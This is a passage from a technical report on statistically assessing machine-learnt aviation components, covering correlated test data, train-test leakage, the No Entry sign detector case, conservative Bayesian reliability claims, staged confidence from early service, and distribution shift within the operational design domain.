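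A weaker correlation across a larger group can reduce the effective sample size even more. Suppose the 100 approaches took place at five airports, 20 at each, and frames from different approaches to the same airport have a correlation of only 0.02. Each frame is then correlated with 999 others in its own approach and 19,000 in the other approaches to that airport. The denominator grows to 1 + 99.9 + 380, and the effective sample size falls from about 990 to about 210. Developers who measure correlation only within approaches would overlook this drop.

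The formula uses one correlation for all pairs of frames in an approach, although frames taken a second apart resemble each other more than frames taken a minute apart. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), which deals with simulations of fluid flow, gives the version for a series of N samples in which the correlation ρₖ depends on the distance k between them:

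N / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/N) · ρₖ), summed over k = 1 to N − 1

If all the ρₖ are equal, this reduces to the formula for groups. If the correlation is 0.99 between neighboring frames and shrinks by 1% with each further frame, 1,000 frames give about as much information as six independent ones. The formula assumes that the average and the variability stay the same throughout the series. This isn't really true of an approach, because the runway fills more and more of the image, so the result is only a rough guide. Recording at a higher frame rate doesn't help, because the extra frames are even more alike.

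Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, measured the effect in 176 video sequences of simulated drone flights. The task is to recognize what a drone intends to do, such as pass through, carry out reconnaissance or strike. The sequences come from 22 flight programs, each rendered eight times with different drones and payloads. Sequences from the same program had a correlation of 0.680 for the drone's speed toward or away from the observer and 0.826 for its relative acceleration. With eight sequences per program, the 176 sequences are equivalent to 30.6 independent ones for speed and 26.0 for acceleration.

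These correlations describe the drones' motion, and a model's errors could be more or less correlated. Su and Zhang also compared two classifiers, one of which was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the other. The 95% interval for this difference ran from 15 to 34 points when they treated the sequences as independent, and from 5 to 45 points when they kept the eight versions of each program together. The second interval is about twice as wide, as one would expect with a quarter of the data.

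### Keeping relatives out of the test set

Correlation within the test set makes the measured error rate less precise, but correlation between the test and training sets is worse because it makes that rate too low. If developers randomly split the frames of a flight between the two sets, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, and the model can succeed by memorizing the flight. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage.

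The drone study shows how large the effect can be. One classifier used only the position and size of the box around the drone. When Su and Zhang held out one sequence at a time for testing and trained on the others, this classifier recognized the intention in 94.3% of cases. When they held out all eight versions of a flight program together, its accuracy fell to 40.8%. Always guessing the most common intention would have scored 27.3%. The accuracy of a classifier based on the drone's appearance fell from 84.7% to 64.8%.

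Another test held out one combination of drone and payload at a time, and the box-based classifier again scored 94.3%. Each held-out flight program still appeared seven times in the training data, flown by other drones, so the classifier may have scored well by recognizing the programs. A second test supports this explanation, because the same box features could be used to identify which of the 22 programs a sequence came from 93.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% by chance.

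For aircraft data, developers should therefore assign whole flights to the training, validation or test set before they extract any frames. This may not be enough, because two aircraft that land on the same runway ten minutes apart record nearly the same scene. If one flight is in the training set and the other is in the test set, information still leaks between the sets. Splitting by airport prevents this, at least if the airports are far enough apart not to share weather on the same day.

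The right way to split the data into training and test sets depends on the claim being tested. If an operator will use the detector at 20 known airports and the training data cover all 20, new flights to those airports are a fair test. If the ODD includes any paved runway of a certain size, the test should use airports that the model has never seen. Splitting by airport leaves fewer groups, and developers may find that their huge collection of images contains only a few dozen independent test cases. A random split would hide this small number without increasing it.

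### The aircraft emergency braking system

Pai's detector for No Entry signs shows how independence enters a safety calculation. The case comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The full system can brake the aircraft as it taxis toward a restricted area, but Pai considers only the part that warns the crew.

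Pai derives his limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ from the severity of a missing warning, which is a minor failure condition with a quantitative safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the machine-learnt component's failure to confirm a sign. An aircraft passes two signs on an average four-hour flight, so Pai halves the figure. He states the result per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs in effect makes it a limit per sign.

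The number of images follows from how quickly the aircraft must stop. It taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 meters per second, and the camera must detect the sign from no more than 85 meters away. The aircraft travels 46 meters if the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 meters per second squared. That leaves about 19 meters, or 1.2 seconds, in which to collect the 12 images, so they are very unlikely to be independent.

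The component needs six detections to confirm a sign, so it fails to confirm the sign if it misses it in seven images. Pai used this rule and assumed that misses are independent to derive his ceiling of about 12.4% misses per image and the requirement of 10%. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a Poisson distribution and allowed a miss rate of 19%, with five detections needed to confirm a sign. Under Pai's binomial model, a component with those values would fail to confirm about 4 signs in 10,000, twice his limit.

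Pai calculates how many images developers need to check the miss rate. He allows the estimate an error of 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 12.4% and 10%, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the error is larger. Under Hoeffding's inequality, developers then need 26,393 independent images, a figure Pai acknowledges is pessimistic. They could reach this total with only 2,200 signs by using all 12 images of each sign, but the images would no longer be independent.

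Pai concedes that "the IID constraint is not met," but says he uses the assumption only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify on data that are not iid. He adds that random misses lie between the best case, in which the component is always right, and the worst, in which it always fails. He concludes that a component with systematic errors will still meet the limit if tests show that it satisfies all the requirements.

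### Testing Pai's reply

A detector might never recognize 1% of signs, perhaps because they are faded or stand at an odd angle, and miss the other signs in 5% of images, independently. Its overall miss rate would be about 6% per image, which meets the 10% requirement. But it would lose at least one sign in a hundred, which is 50 times the limit on lost signs. It would still meet the per-image requirement if it missed the other signs in 9% of images.

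Meeting the per-image requirement therefore does not ensure that the component meets the limit. The component can meet the limit only if the detector has such a blind spot for at most 1 sign in 5,000. A blind spot of that size adds 0.02 percentage points to the per-image miss rate, which Pai's 26,393 images are meant to measure only to within 1.2 points.

An engineer would also get little warning from the effective sample size. In the version with 9% misses on ordinary signs, the correlation between images of the same sign is only about 0.09, so the 12 images are worth about six independent ones, a reduction an engineer might tolerate. But the component loses about 200 times as many signs as the 5 in 100,000 that the independent calculation predicts. The effective sample size describes how precisely a test measures the average miss rate, but this component's safety depends on how often seven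 misses fall on the same sign.

Pai does set one requirement that applies to groups of images, a tolerable miss ratio of 18.7% per sign, or at most two misses in 12 images. This would expose a sign that the model never detects. But a detector that missed exactly 10% of images, independently, would exceed the ratio at about one sign in nine while comfortably meeting the safety limit. The ratio may help identify sequences to investigate, but developers can't require every sign to meet it.

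His reply holds up because the requirements still include the original one, that the whole component must lose fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. If developers test this directly on real sequences, they don't need to assume anything about how misses within a sequence are related. The risk is that they will test the per-image requirement instead, because it is much easier, and rely on the binomial calculation for the rest, which would mean using the iid assumption for verification after all.

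Salay and colleagues take the same step in their work on cars. They consider a laser-based detector that must notice a stopped car ahead. They calculate that it takes at least 14 misses to interrupt the braking for dangerously long, and that the braking car takes at most 55 frames to stop. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. After adding a margin for sampling error and treating the misses as independent, they find a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a drive toward a stopped car includes 14 misses. If one car in a thousand looked so unusual that the detector always missed it, the true probability would be at least ten times higher. In their conclusions, they concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, and they propose separate calculations for typical and unusual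 cars.

### Counting encounters instead of images

The direct test treats each encounter with a sign as one trial, in which the component receives the whole sequence of images and either confirms the sign or loses it. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues make the general case for this approach in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*. Control software runs repeatedly on slowly changing inputs, and the equipment it controls can usually tolerate a short burst of errors, so they define system failure by what the software does over successive runs.

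Pai's limit requires about 15,000 failure-free trials at 95% confidence, and each trial must therefore be a separate encounter. If developers allow one failure, they need about 23,700 encounters. At 99.9% confidence, which matches the risk Pai accepts for his image count, a test with no failures requires about 34,500.

The 26,393 images in the test set would be independent only if each came from a separate encounter with a sign. Developers with that many independent images would already have had more encounters than the direct test needs at 95% confidence. To run that test, they would only have to keep the whole sequence of images from each encounter instead of a single image.

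A smaller test can also reveal a serious blind spot. If the detector always misses the same 1% of signs, 300 independent encounters have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Developers can find out fairly early whether the misses are heavily concentrated on certain signs, but they need many more encounters to show that the component meets its limit.

At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters take 7,500 flights. The encounters also have to be independent, but an aircraft that keeps returning to the same airports will pass the same signs repeatedly. If the 15,000 encounters take place at 100 airports, 150 at each, and results at the same airport have a correlation of 0.05, then by the formula for groups they are equivalent to about 1,800 independent encounters.

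## Can reliability be claimed from correlated tests or from early service?

Assessors who doubt that their test samples are independent need another assumption about how the samples are related. The easiest is that flights are independent of one another, even though frames within a flight are not.

### Resampling whole flights

To estimate an error rate per frame on this assumption, developers draw flights at random from their collection, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have as many as they started with. They include all the frames from a flight each time it is drawn. They then calculate the error rate of this new collection, repeat the procedure several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, does the same with 76 tasks, repeating the procedure 5,000 times and keeping all test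 cases derived from one task together.

Suppose a detector misses the runway in 100 of 100,000 frames, and all the misses fall in one of 100 approaches. If the frames were independent, the 95% interval for the miss rate would be about 0.8 to 1.2 per thousand frames. When developers resample whole approaches, the bad one is sometimes left out and sometimes appears three times, so the interval is 0 to 3 per thousand.

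Resampling does not work on a record without failures. Every resampled collection is also free of failures, so the interval has zero width, the same fault Langford found in the bell-curve shortcut. Developers must instead use the failure-free bound with flights as trials, and 100 clean flights show only that fewer than about 3% of flights contain a failure. If flights to the same airport resemble each other, developers should resample airports rather than flights, but five airports are too few for this to work well.

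### Bounds for dependence that fades

Another approach keeps the sequence of frames and assumes that dependence between frames fades over time. Let β(*a*) measure how much, on average, knowledge of all frames so far can change the probability of any event that starts *a* frames later. A sequence is mixing (in one common sense) if β(*a*) shrinks to zero as *a* grows.

To use this, developers keep only every a-th frame, which leaves m = n/a of them. If these were independent, the model would pass on all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. A proof can replace the real frames with independent ones, one at a time, and each of the m − 1 replacements changes any probability by at most β(a). Therefore

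P(no failure in n frames) ≤ (1 − p)ᵐ + (m − 1) · β(a)

and m is the reduced sample count. If β(a) is 0.99 to the power a, 100,000 clean frames with a gap of 1,000 count as 100, and the second term adds about 0.4%. Developers can then claim a failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence, whereas independence would have given 0.003%. The effective sample size for a correlation that fades at the same speed would be about 500. The mixing bound is stricter because it covers every kind of dependence that β allows, not only correlation between pairs.

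β is hard to know because measuring how slowly the most persistent conditions fade would require recordings much longer than those conditions last. Some dependence never fades, since a detector that can't read a particular sign will still fail to read it next year. Mixing describes passing cloud or camera noise within a flight fairly well, but counting whole flights also deals with those, without requiring a value for β.

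If a model of the dependence is fitted to the data and is slightly wrong, collecting more data can make the confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this for chains of AI agents that pass work to each other. The error from the model stays the same size as data accumulate, while the confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With enough data, the interval almost always misses the true value, and nothing in the output reveals this.

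A certificate based on the mathematics of betting does not require independent tests. Suppose the chance of failure is at least p on every test, whatever happened before. An observer starts with one dollar and bets all the money on a pass each time, at odds that would be fair if the chance of failure were exactly p. Since no bet is favorable, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A model that keeps passing brings the observer to 20 dollars after about 3/p tests, the same number as in the failure-free bound. But this refutes only the claim that the chance of failure was at least p on every test. That chance may have been low only because the aircraft flew in clear air throughout.

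### The Klotz model

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but isn't sure. They describe the tests with Klotz's (1973) model, in which an execution's chance of failure depends on whether the previous one failed. An execution is one unit of operation, such as a flight or an encounter with a sign.

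The model has two unknowns. One is x, the overall probability that an execution fails, and the other is λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. These determine q, the chance of a failure after a success. The overall probability has to be x at every step, so x = λx + q(1 − x), which gives

q = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

The chance of n executions without a failure is then (1 − x)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. If λ equals x, this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ, the formula for independent tests. If λ is larger than x, failures and successes cluster. If λ = 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per execution has a 0.9999 chance of passing any number of tests.

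Between the extremes, a system with x = 1 in 1,000 and λ = 0.9 fails in bursts of ten on average. It has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests, compared with 5% for an independent system with the same x. An assessor who knew the burst length could correct for it by asking for ten times as many tests, but λ is normally as uncertain as x.

### Finding the most pessimistic prior

A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of x and λ before testing. Few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference instead reports the lowest confidence compatible with the few beliefs they can justify. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor states four things:

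- a floor below which x cannot lie, which may be zero;
- the probability θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit b;
- the probability φ₁ that successive executions are negatively dependent, so that outcomes tend to alternate;
- the probability φ₂ that they are positively dependent, so that outcomes tend to cluster.

The remaining probability, 1 − φ₁ − φ₂, is the assessor's belief in independence.

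By Bayes' theorem, a system that was more likely to produce the observed record gains weight. To find the worst case, Salako and Zhao therefore place the probability of acceptable systems where the record is least likely, and the probability of unacceptable systems where it is most likely. For a record without failures, the acceptable systems only just meet the goal and their outcomes alternate as much as possible. The unacceptable ones lie just above the limit b, and as many of them as φ₂ allows have perfectly correlated outcomes. The lowest confidence that the system meets the limit is then

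θG / (θG + (1 − θ − φ₂)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ₂(1 − b))

where G is the chance that a system exactly at the goal passes all n tests, roughly (1 − ε)ⁿ. (The formula is exact when φ₁ is at least θ, but a smaller φ₁ makes almost no difference.)

The table applies it to their first example, in which the assessor is 75% confident in a goal of 1 failure in 100,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The last column adds a 5% belief in positive dependence.

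| Executions without failure | Confidence, independence assumed | Confidence, 5% belief in positive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | below 0.1% |

### Why a clean record can lower confidence

The last column falls because, as tests are added, passing them all becomes less likely for a system that only just meets the goal of 1 in 100,000, but not for a perfectly correlated one. The system that just meets the goal would pass 300,000 independent tests only 5% of the time, so a record that clean begins to need another explanation. The perfectly correlated system represents explanations the assessor has not ruled out. Perhaps the tests were all easy, or the people who checked the outputs overlooked failures.

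Much of the fall in confidence comes from the method's pessimistic assumption that every acceptable system only just meets the goal. If an assessor could justify some belief that the system is much better than that, confidence would decline later. If the system may have no faults (ε = 0), confidence never declines. In Salako and Zhao's example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, the assessor is 70% confident that the system has no faults. With a 5% belief in positive dependence, confidence would rise and level off near 93%. For confidence to reach 99%, that belief would have to be below about 0.7%.

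Small doubts have large effects when the assessor wants high confidence, because a claim at 99% confidence leaves room for only 1% of doubt from all causes. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor whose goal is a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and who has seen 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who assumes the tests are independent can claim, at 99% confidence, a failure probability below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead gives a prior probability of 0.35% to positive dependence between tests, that bound rises to 1 in 10.

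Assuming independence does little harm while the number of tests is small, because the main worry is still that an unreliable system with independent failures could have passed them. It also does little harm if the only doubt concerns negative dependence, which a long clean record makes implausible. In their earlier paper, Salako and Zhao gave three assessors complete prior distributions for the failure probability, each with an average of 1 in 10,000, and a 5% belief in each kind of dependence. Every assessor's confidence rose and then fell. The confidence of the assessor who was most confident at the start stayed close to the result for independent tests the longest.

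A few failures can make it possible to claim reliability from correlated tests. If outcomes were perfectly correlated, the tests would produce only successes or only failures, so a single failure among successes rules that possibility out. The worst remaining explanation has λ below 1, and a long enough run of later successes makes it unlikely. Salako and Zhao show this for self-driving cars, with a limit of one fatal event per 100 million miles and a goal 100 times stricter. Confidence eventually falls toward zero if there are no failures, but can eventually approach certainty if there are some. Each extra failure greatly increases the miles required, and consecutive failures increase them more than isolated ones do.

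This recovery depends on how much detail the failure records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, separate false alarms from missed detections. In one of their cases, an analysis that ignores the type of failure recovers 95% confidence after a single failure, but an analysis that accounts for the type never does. A developer who logs a runway detector's failures only as "error", without recording the type, could therefore claim too much confidence from an analysis that looks cautious.

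### When testing is futile

Some prior beliefs are too weak for any amount of testing to help. Suppose the assessor of the reactor system is 70% confident that it is faultless and gives positive dependence between test results a probability of at least 30%. That is enough to cover every case in which the system has faults, so in the worst case every faulty system has perfectly correlated test results. Passing tests barely distinguishes such a system from a faultless one, and confidence stays at 70% however many tests the system passes.

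The result is worse when failures occur. If they are few and isolated and φ₂ ≥ θ, confidence is zero however many successes follow. The same is true of a few clustered failures if φ₁ ≥ θ. Salako and Zhao advise assessors in this position to find stronger evidence before they start testing.

This also limits which data the method can use. If each frame of an approach counts as an execution, an assessor should be nearly certain that the executions are positively dependent, so the calculation would return little more than the prior belief. The method becomes useful once developers have grouped the frames into flights or encounters and want to know how much any remaining doubt about independence matters. Even then, the Klotz model assumes that each outcome depends directly only on the previous one, and in a fixed way. Salako and Zhao note that it can't represent bad weather that returns at certain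 times of the year or along certain flight paths.

### Growing confidence in service

All these methods reduce what a test campaign can show, and test campaigns were already too short. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the lifetime of a successful aircraft type at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, against perhaps 10³ test flights before certification. They argue that when service begins, an authority needs confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

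The argument starts from the probability F that the software has no faults of the relevant kind, which the authority judges from the development work. If faulty software fails on a flight with probability q, then

P(n flights without failure) = F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, so an authority that is 99% sure the software is faultless can be at least 99% sure of a lifetime without failures.

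Test flights and early service without failures add to this by making it less likely that the software is faulty. Because q is unknown, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out the most pessimistic prediction. A large q would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny q would cause none in the next period either, so the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction lies in between.

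By this calculation, a thousand clean test flights add almost nothing to a claim about 10⁸ flights. When F is above 0.9, Rushby and colleagues find a substantial gain only if the clean flights make up more than a tenth of the total. If they make up exactly a tenth, confidence rises from 90% to about 93%.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies the argument to planning the growth of a fleet, using self-driving vehicles as the example. The table gives the prior probability of faultless software that an authority needs to reach a chosen confidence in safety over the next period.

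| Next period, as a multiple of all past operation | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |

With a prior of 92%, 1,000 clean test flights would support 5,000 more at 95% confidence, and the resulting 6,000 would support another 30,000. Seven stages would take the type past 100 million flights. The gain is smaller in calendar time, because a growing fleet completes the supported flights sooner. If aircraft enter service at a constant rate, one clean year supports about 1.45 further years, not five. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, the manufacturer quadruples production after five years, which cuts the period covered from 7.2 years to 4.5. The period takes three years to recover.

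These confidence levels are far below what aviation requires for catastrophic failures. Suppose the first fleet will fly 10,000 hours. At one failure per billion hours, the permitted risk for that period is 1 in 100,000. If the test program also lasted 10,000 hours without a failure, the worst-case formula reduces the initial doubt about the software to roughly a quarter of its value. The authority would therefore need development evidence that justifies a doubt of no more than 4 in 100,000 before the first test flight.

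Rushby and colleagues accept that the argument depends on development evidence. They offer it as an explanation of why certification of conventional software works, and propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail. Bishop and colleagues consider a failure probability of zero plausible for very simple systems, perhaps including a safety monitor that brakes for a fixed obstacle, but not generally for complex functions that rely on machine learning.

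They suggest replacing "no faults" with "a failure probability below some very small value". Over a short period the two are almost the same. In their example, the developers are 80% confident that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and they want a 90% chance of no accident during trials. Each month of driving without an accident then supports three times as much further driving. The approximation holds for about the first million kilometers but fails over longer periods. If the chosen value is 1 in 1,000, the formula still uses that failure rate after a billion trips without a failure, unless other evidence has since lowered the value. A single accident in early operation would remove all confidence.

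### Updates and new conditions

Staged claims assume that the system stays the same from one stage to the next, but developers who find a fault will want to fix it. They may then restart the count of successful flights from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is stricter to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. For example, an observer with no prior opinion needs 1,000 flights without a failure for an even chance that the next 1,000 will also have none. If a failure occurs during those first 1,000 flights, keeping the record raises the requirement to about 2,400 successful flights in total, so at least 1,400 must follow the failure.

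Engineers can often reasonably assume that a fix to conventional software did no harm, because they can trace which lines changed. Retraining can change every weight in a network, and the new version may fail on inputs that the old one handled. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to learned systems may make the failure probability rise and fall without clearly improving. They would count the record from before a change only if developers can show convincingly that the change did not reduce safety. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the time between significant updates.

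New conditions invalidate the argument even if the software stays the same. The argument uses the flights in one stage to predict reliability in the next, so both sets of flights must come from the same distribution. But a growing fleet flies to new airports, and a first stage that runs from April to September includes no winter flights. Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where the fleet will operate.

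Software without faults remains fault-free in any season and at any airport within its operational design domain. Confidence that comes from F therefore still holds when conditions change, but confidence that comes from flights without failures may not. An authority that approves a learned model known to make some errors has to rely mostly on those flights.

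## Why do operating conditions differ from the test data?

Staged approval of a growing fleet works only if the next flights resemble the previous ones. Keeping the aircraft inside its operational design domain (ODD) does not ensure this, because the mix of conditions can change within those limits. Any difference between the distribution of the test data and the operational distribution is called a distribution shift.

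### Three kinds of shift

Each test case pairs an input x with its correct answer y. The probability of a pair factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a runway detector tested in summer might be used in winter, when snow covers the surrounding fields. The runway hasn't moved, but the model receives images that were rare or absent in the test data.

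In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(y), differs between the test data and service, but each kind of case looks the same. Suppose a model warns of vehicles on the runway, misses 1% of them, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of empty runways. If half the test approaches include a vehicle, 99.9% of warnings in the test are correct. If only one approach in 10,000 does in service, about 9% of warnings are correct, and crews may learn to ignore them.

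In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input needs a different answer. Suppose a model has learned to judge distance from how wide the runway looks, using runways 45 meters wide. A 60-meter runway seen from four kilometers looks as wide as a 45-meter one seen from three, so the model's answer is a kilometer short. The cause is a variable z, here the true width, that the model does not receive:

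P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x), summed over z

If the mix of widths changes, the best answer for a given image changes too. Developers can sometimes correct a failure rate for covariate shift by reweighting old test results, but concept shift makes the old answers wrong.

Machine-learning researchers often divide shifts differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) separates changes in how a scene looks, such as weather or lighting, from changes in what it contains, such as a new type of object. Both are changes in the inputs, so a developer who considers only these two categories could overlook label shift and concept shift.

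### How the differences arise

Flight tests favor good conditions. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, a study with Airbus, that rules restrict data collection in flight and that collecting data outside normal conditions is dangerous. Their real images show 27 airports, all in the United States. The researchers used only 1,000 of these images, from 19 airports, for training because pictures of the same airport were so alike.

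Simulated images avoid the danger, but developers still select what goes into them. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) present about 110,000 synthetic runway images from five virtual globes and flight simulators in *LARD 2.0*. They started with the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because the satellite pictures were poor. They also discarded about a quarter of the planned images, for reasons such as missing or badly degraded markings or a camera position inside a hill. This is a sensible way to remove rendering faults, but it probably also favors runways with fresh paint.

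The original collection, *LARD* (2023), covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. A detector could do well on it without having to tell parallel runways apart. Both versions assume clear weather, partly because some of the image sources cannot show night or bad weather. A satellite picture also shows an airport in only one season.

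Synthetic images differ from real ones in two ways, which *Scalable Modular Synthetic Data Generation for Advancing Aerial Autonomy* (2022) calls the appearance gap and the content gap. The appearance gap is the difference in how the images look, and a better simulator can narrow it. The content gap is the difference in which objects the scenes contain and how they are arranged. More realistic rendering doesn't add objects that the simulated scenes lack, such as a construction crane beside the runway.

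Even if the test data matched operating conditions perfectly at first, the match would not last. Airports repaint runway markings, which Bougacha and colleagues mention as one reason why the runway coordinates in a public database can be several meters off. Lenses collect dirt and scratches, and since every camera in the fleet gets older, the resulting shift in the images tends to go in one direction. Procedures also change. If an airport raises its approach angle from 3 to 3.2 degrees to reduce noise, every approach there changes by the same amount, and all of them may still be within the ODD.

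### When the system changes its own inputs

A recorded test set fixes the inputs in advance, but in flight the model's output can affect the next camera image. If a landing system estimates that the runway is slightly further left than it is, the autopilot steers left, and the next image shows the runway from an unusual angle. Recorded landings contain few such views. The real footage in *LARD*, for example, comes from commercial flights whose pilots kept the aircraft on a normal approach.

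Suppose, as a simple worst case, that the model errs on a fraction ε of images from the normal path, and that one error takes the aircraft to a position from which the model errs on every later image. The chance that an error has occurred by image t is about εt, so the expected number of errors over T images is about εT²/2. A test on recorded images would predict only εT. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 300 images per approach, the prediction would be 0.03 errors per approach, while the actual average would be 4.5. Real systems should do much better, because filters smooth the output and a good model recovers from small deviations, but a test on recorded images can't show whether the model recovers.

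Crews' decisions also affect which images the detector receives. Suppose 2% of approaches are foggy, and crews use the runway detector on every foggy approach but only one in ten clear ones. Fog then accounts for 17% of its use. The hypothetical detector that misses 1 image in 1,000 in clear air and 50 in 1,000 in fog would miss about 9 in 1,000 overall, instead of the 2 expected from the weather statistics. If a crew abandons a foggy approach and tries again, the detector receives a second set of foggy images.

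Crews may also come to rely on a system that works well. Pai's safety assessment assumes that pilots look out for No Entry signs themselves. If they look less often after a year of accurate warnings, a sign that the model misses becomes more dangerous, even though neither the model nor its inputs have changed.

### Representativeness against coverage

A test set is representative if its mix of conditions matches the operational distribution. It has coverage if it contains every relevant condition, however rare. With limited samples, developers usually have to trade some of one for the other.

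Suppose snow hides the runway markings on one approach in 10,000. A representative set of 10,000 approaches has a 37% chance of containing no such approach. To show with 95% confidence that the detector fails on fewer than 1% of approaches with markings hidden by snow, developers need to test it on 300 of them without a failure. A representative set would need about 3 million approaches to include that many.

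Developers could build a test set in which half the approaches have hidden runway markings. If the detector misses the runway on 1 in 1,000 ordinary approaches and 200 in 1,000 with hidden markings, its error rate on this set is about 10%. If hidden markings are very rare in service, its error rate there would be about 0.1%. The test set gives a good estimate of the error rate in each condition, but estimating the overall rate in service also requires knowing how often each condition occurs.

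The test set developers need depends on the claim they want to support. To estimate an average failure rate, they need a set that matches the mix of conditions in operation. But if the FAA's rule of assigning weather a probability of 1 also applies to hidden markings, the relevant figure is the 200 in 1,000.

LARD 2.0 leans toward covering the range of permitted conditions rather than matching how often they occur. Bougacha and colleagues take the same number of images of each runway and draw the aircraft's position uniformly from the permitted ranges, including a lateral angle of up to 3 degrees either side of the centerline. Real approaches cluster near the centerline. If their lateral angles had a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, about 68% of real images would lie within 0.3 degrees of the centerline, compared with 10% of the synthetic ones. Developers could produce a more representative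 set with the same image generator, which can also use recorded flight paths.

### Sorting data by the design domain

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe the operational design domain (ODD) in terms of the data a model may receive. They wrote the paper as groundwork for an industry standard on machine learning in aircraft. They first list parameters in three groups: the environment, such as temperature and rain; the operation, such as altitude and pitch; and the health of the system, such as worn or failed sensors. They then give each parameter a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution of how often its values occur.

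One example is a model used during takeoff, with operating conditions described by altitude and Mach number, which is airspeed divided by the speed of sound. The specified domain for the machine-learnt component runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The model handles only altitudes at or above sea level because there is too little data from below it. The categories below refer to the model's narrower domain.

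| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
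| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | The same point, wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Apparently inside, but outside if the domain had included a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

How an input is classified depends on whether it is compared with the model's domain or with that of the component containing the model. A takeoff from 1,300 feet below sea level at Mach 0.4 is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component, so the component must handle it without relying on the model.

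The specified domain can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the designers meant to include these aircraft, data that look like outliers come from normal operation, and the domain should extend to perhaps Mach 0.5.

Novelty, a form of concept shift, is the most troublesome category. For example, sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. A model that doesn't receive the temperature can't tell warm air from cooler air and gives an answer suited to different conditions. (A drop from Mach 0.3 to 0.225 at a fixed airspeed is only illustrative, since it would require air at nearly 200 °C.) Kaakai and colleagues point out that a check during flight may not detect novelty, because engineers who knew what to measure would already have made it a parameter. They recommend a more thorough search for parameters during development,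 and say that developers usually discover such gaps through testing, review of the domain or experience in service.

Developers' data may not fit even a well-defined domain. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the original LARD collection were inside the range of approach positions they had chosen as the operational design domain (ODD). Position also did little to predict whether their runway detector would fail. Across 2,212 test images, the detector made errors on about 20% of those inside the range and 22% of those outside.

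### Deriving the domain from recorded data

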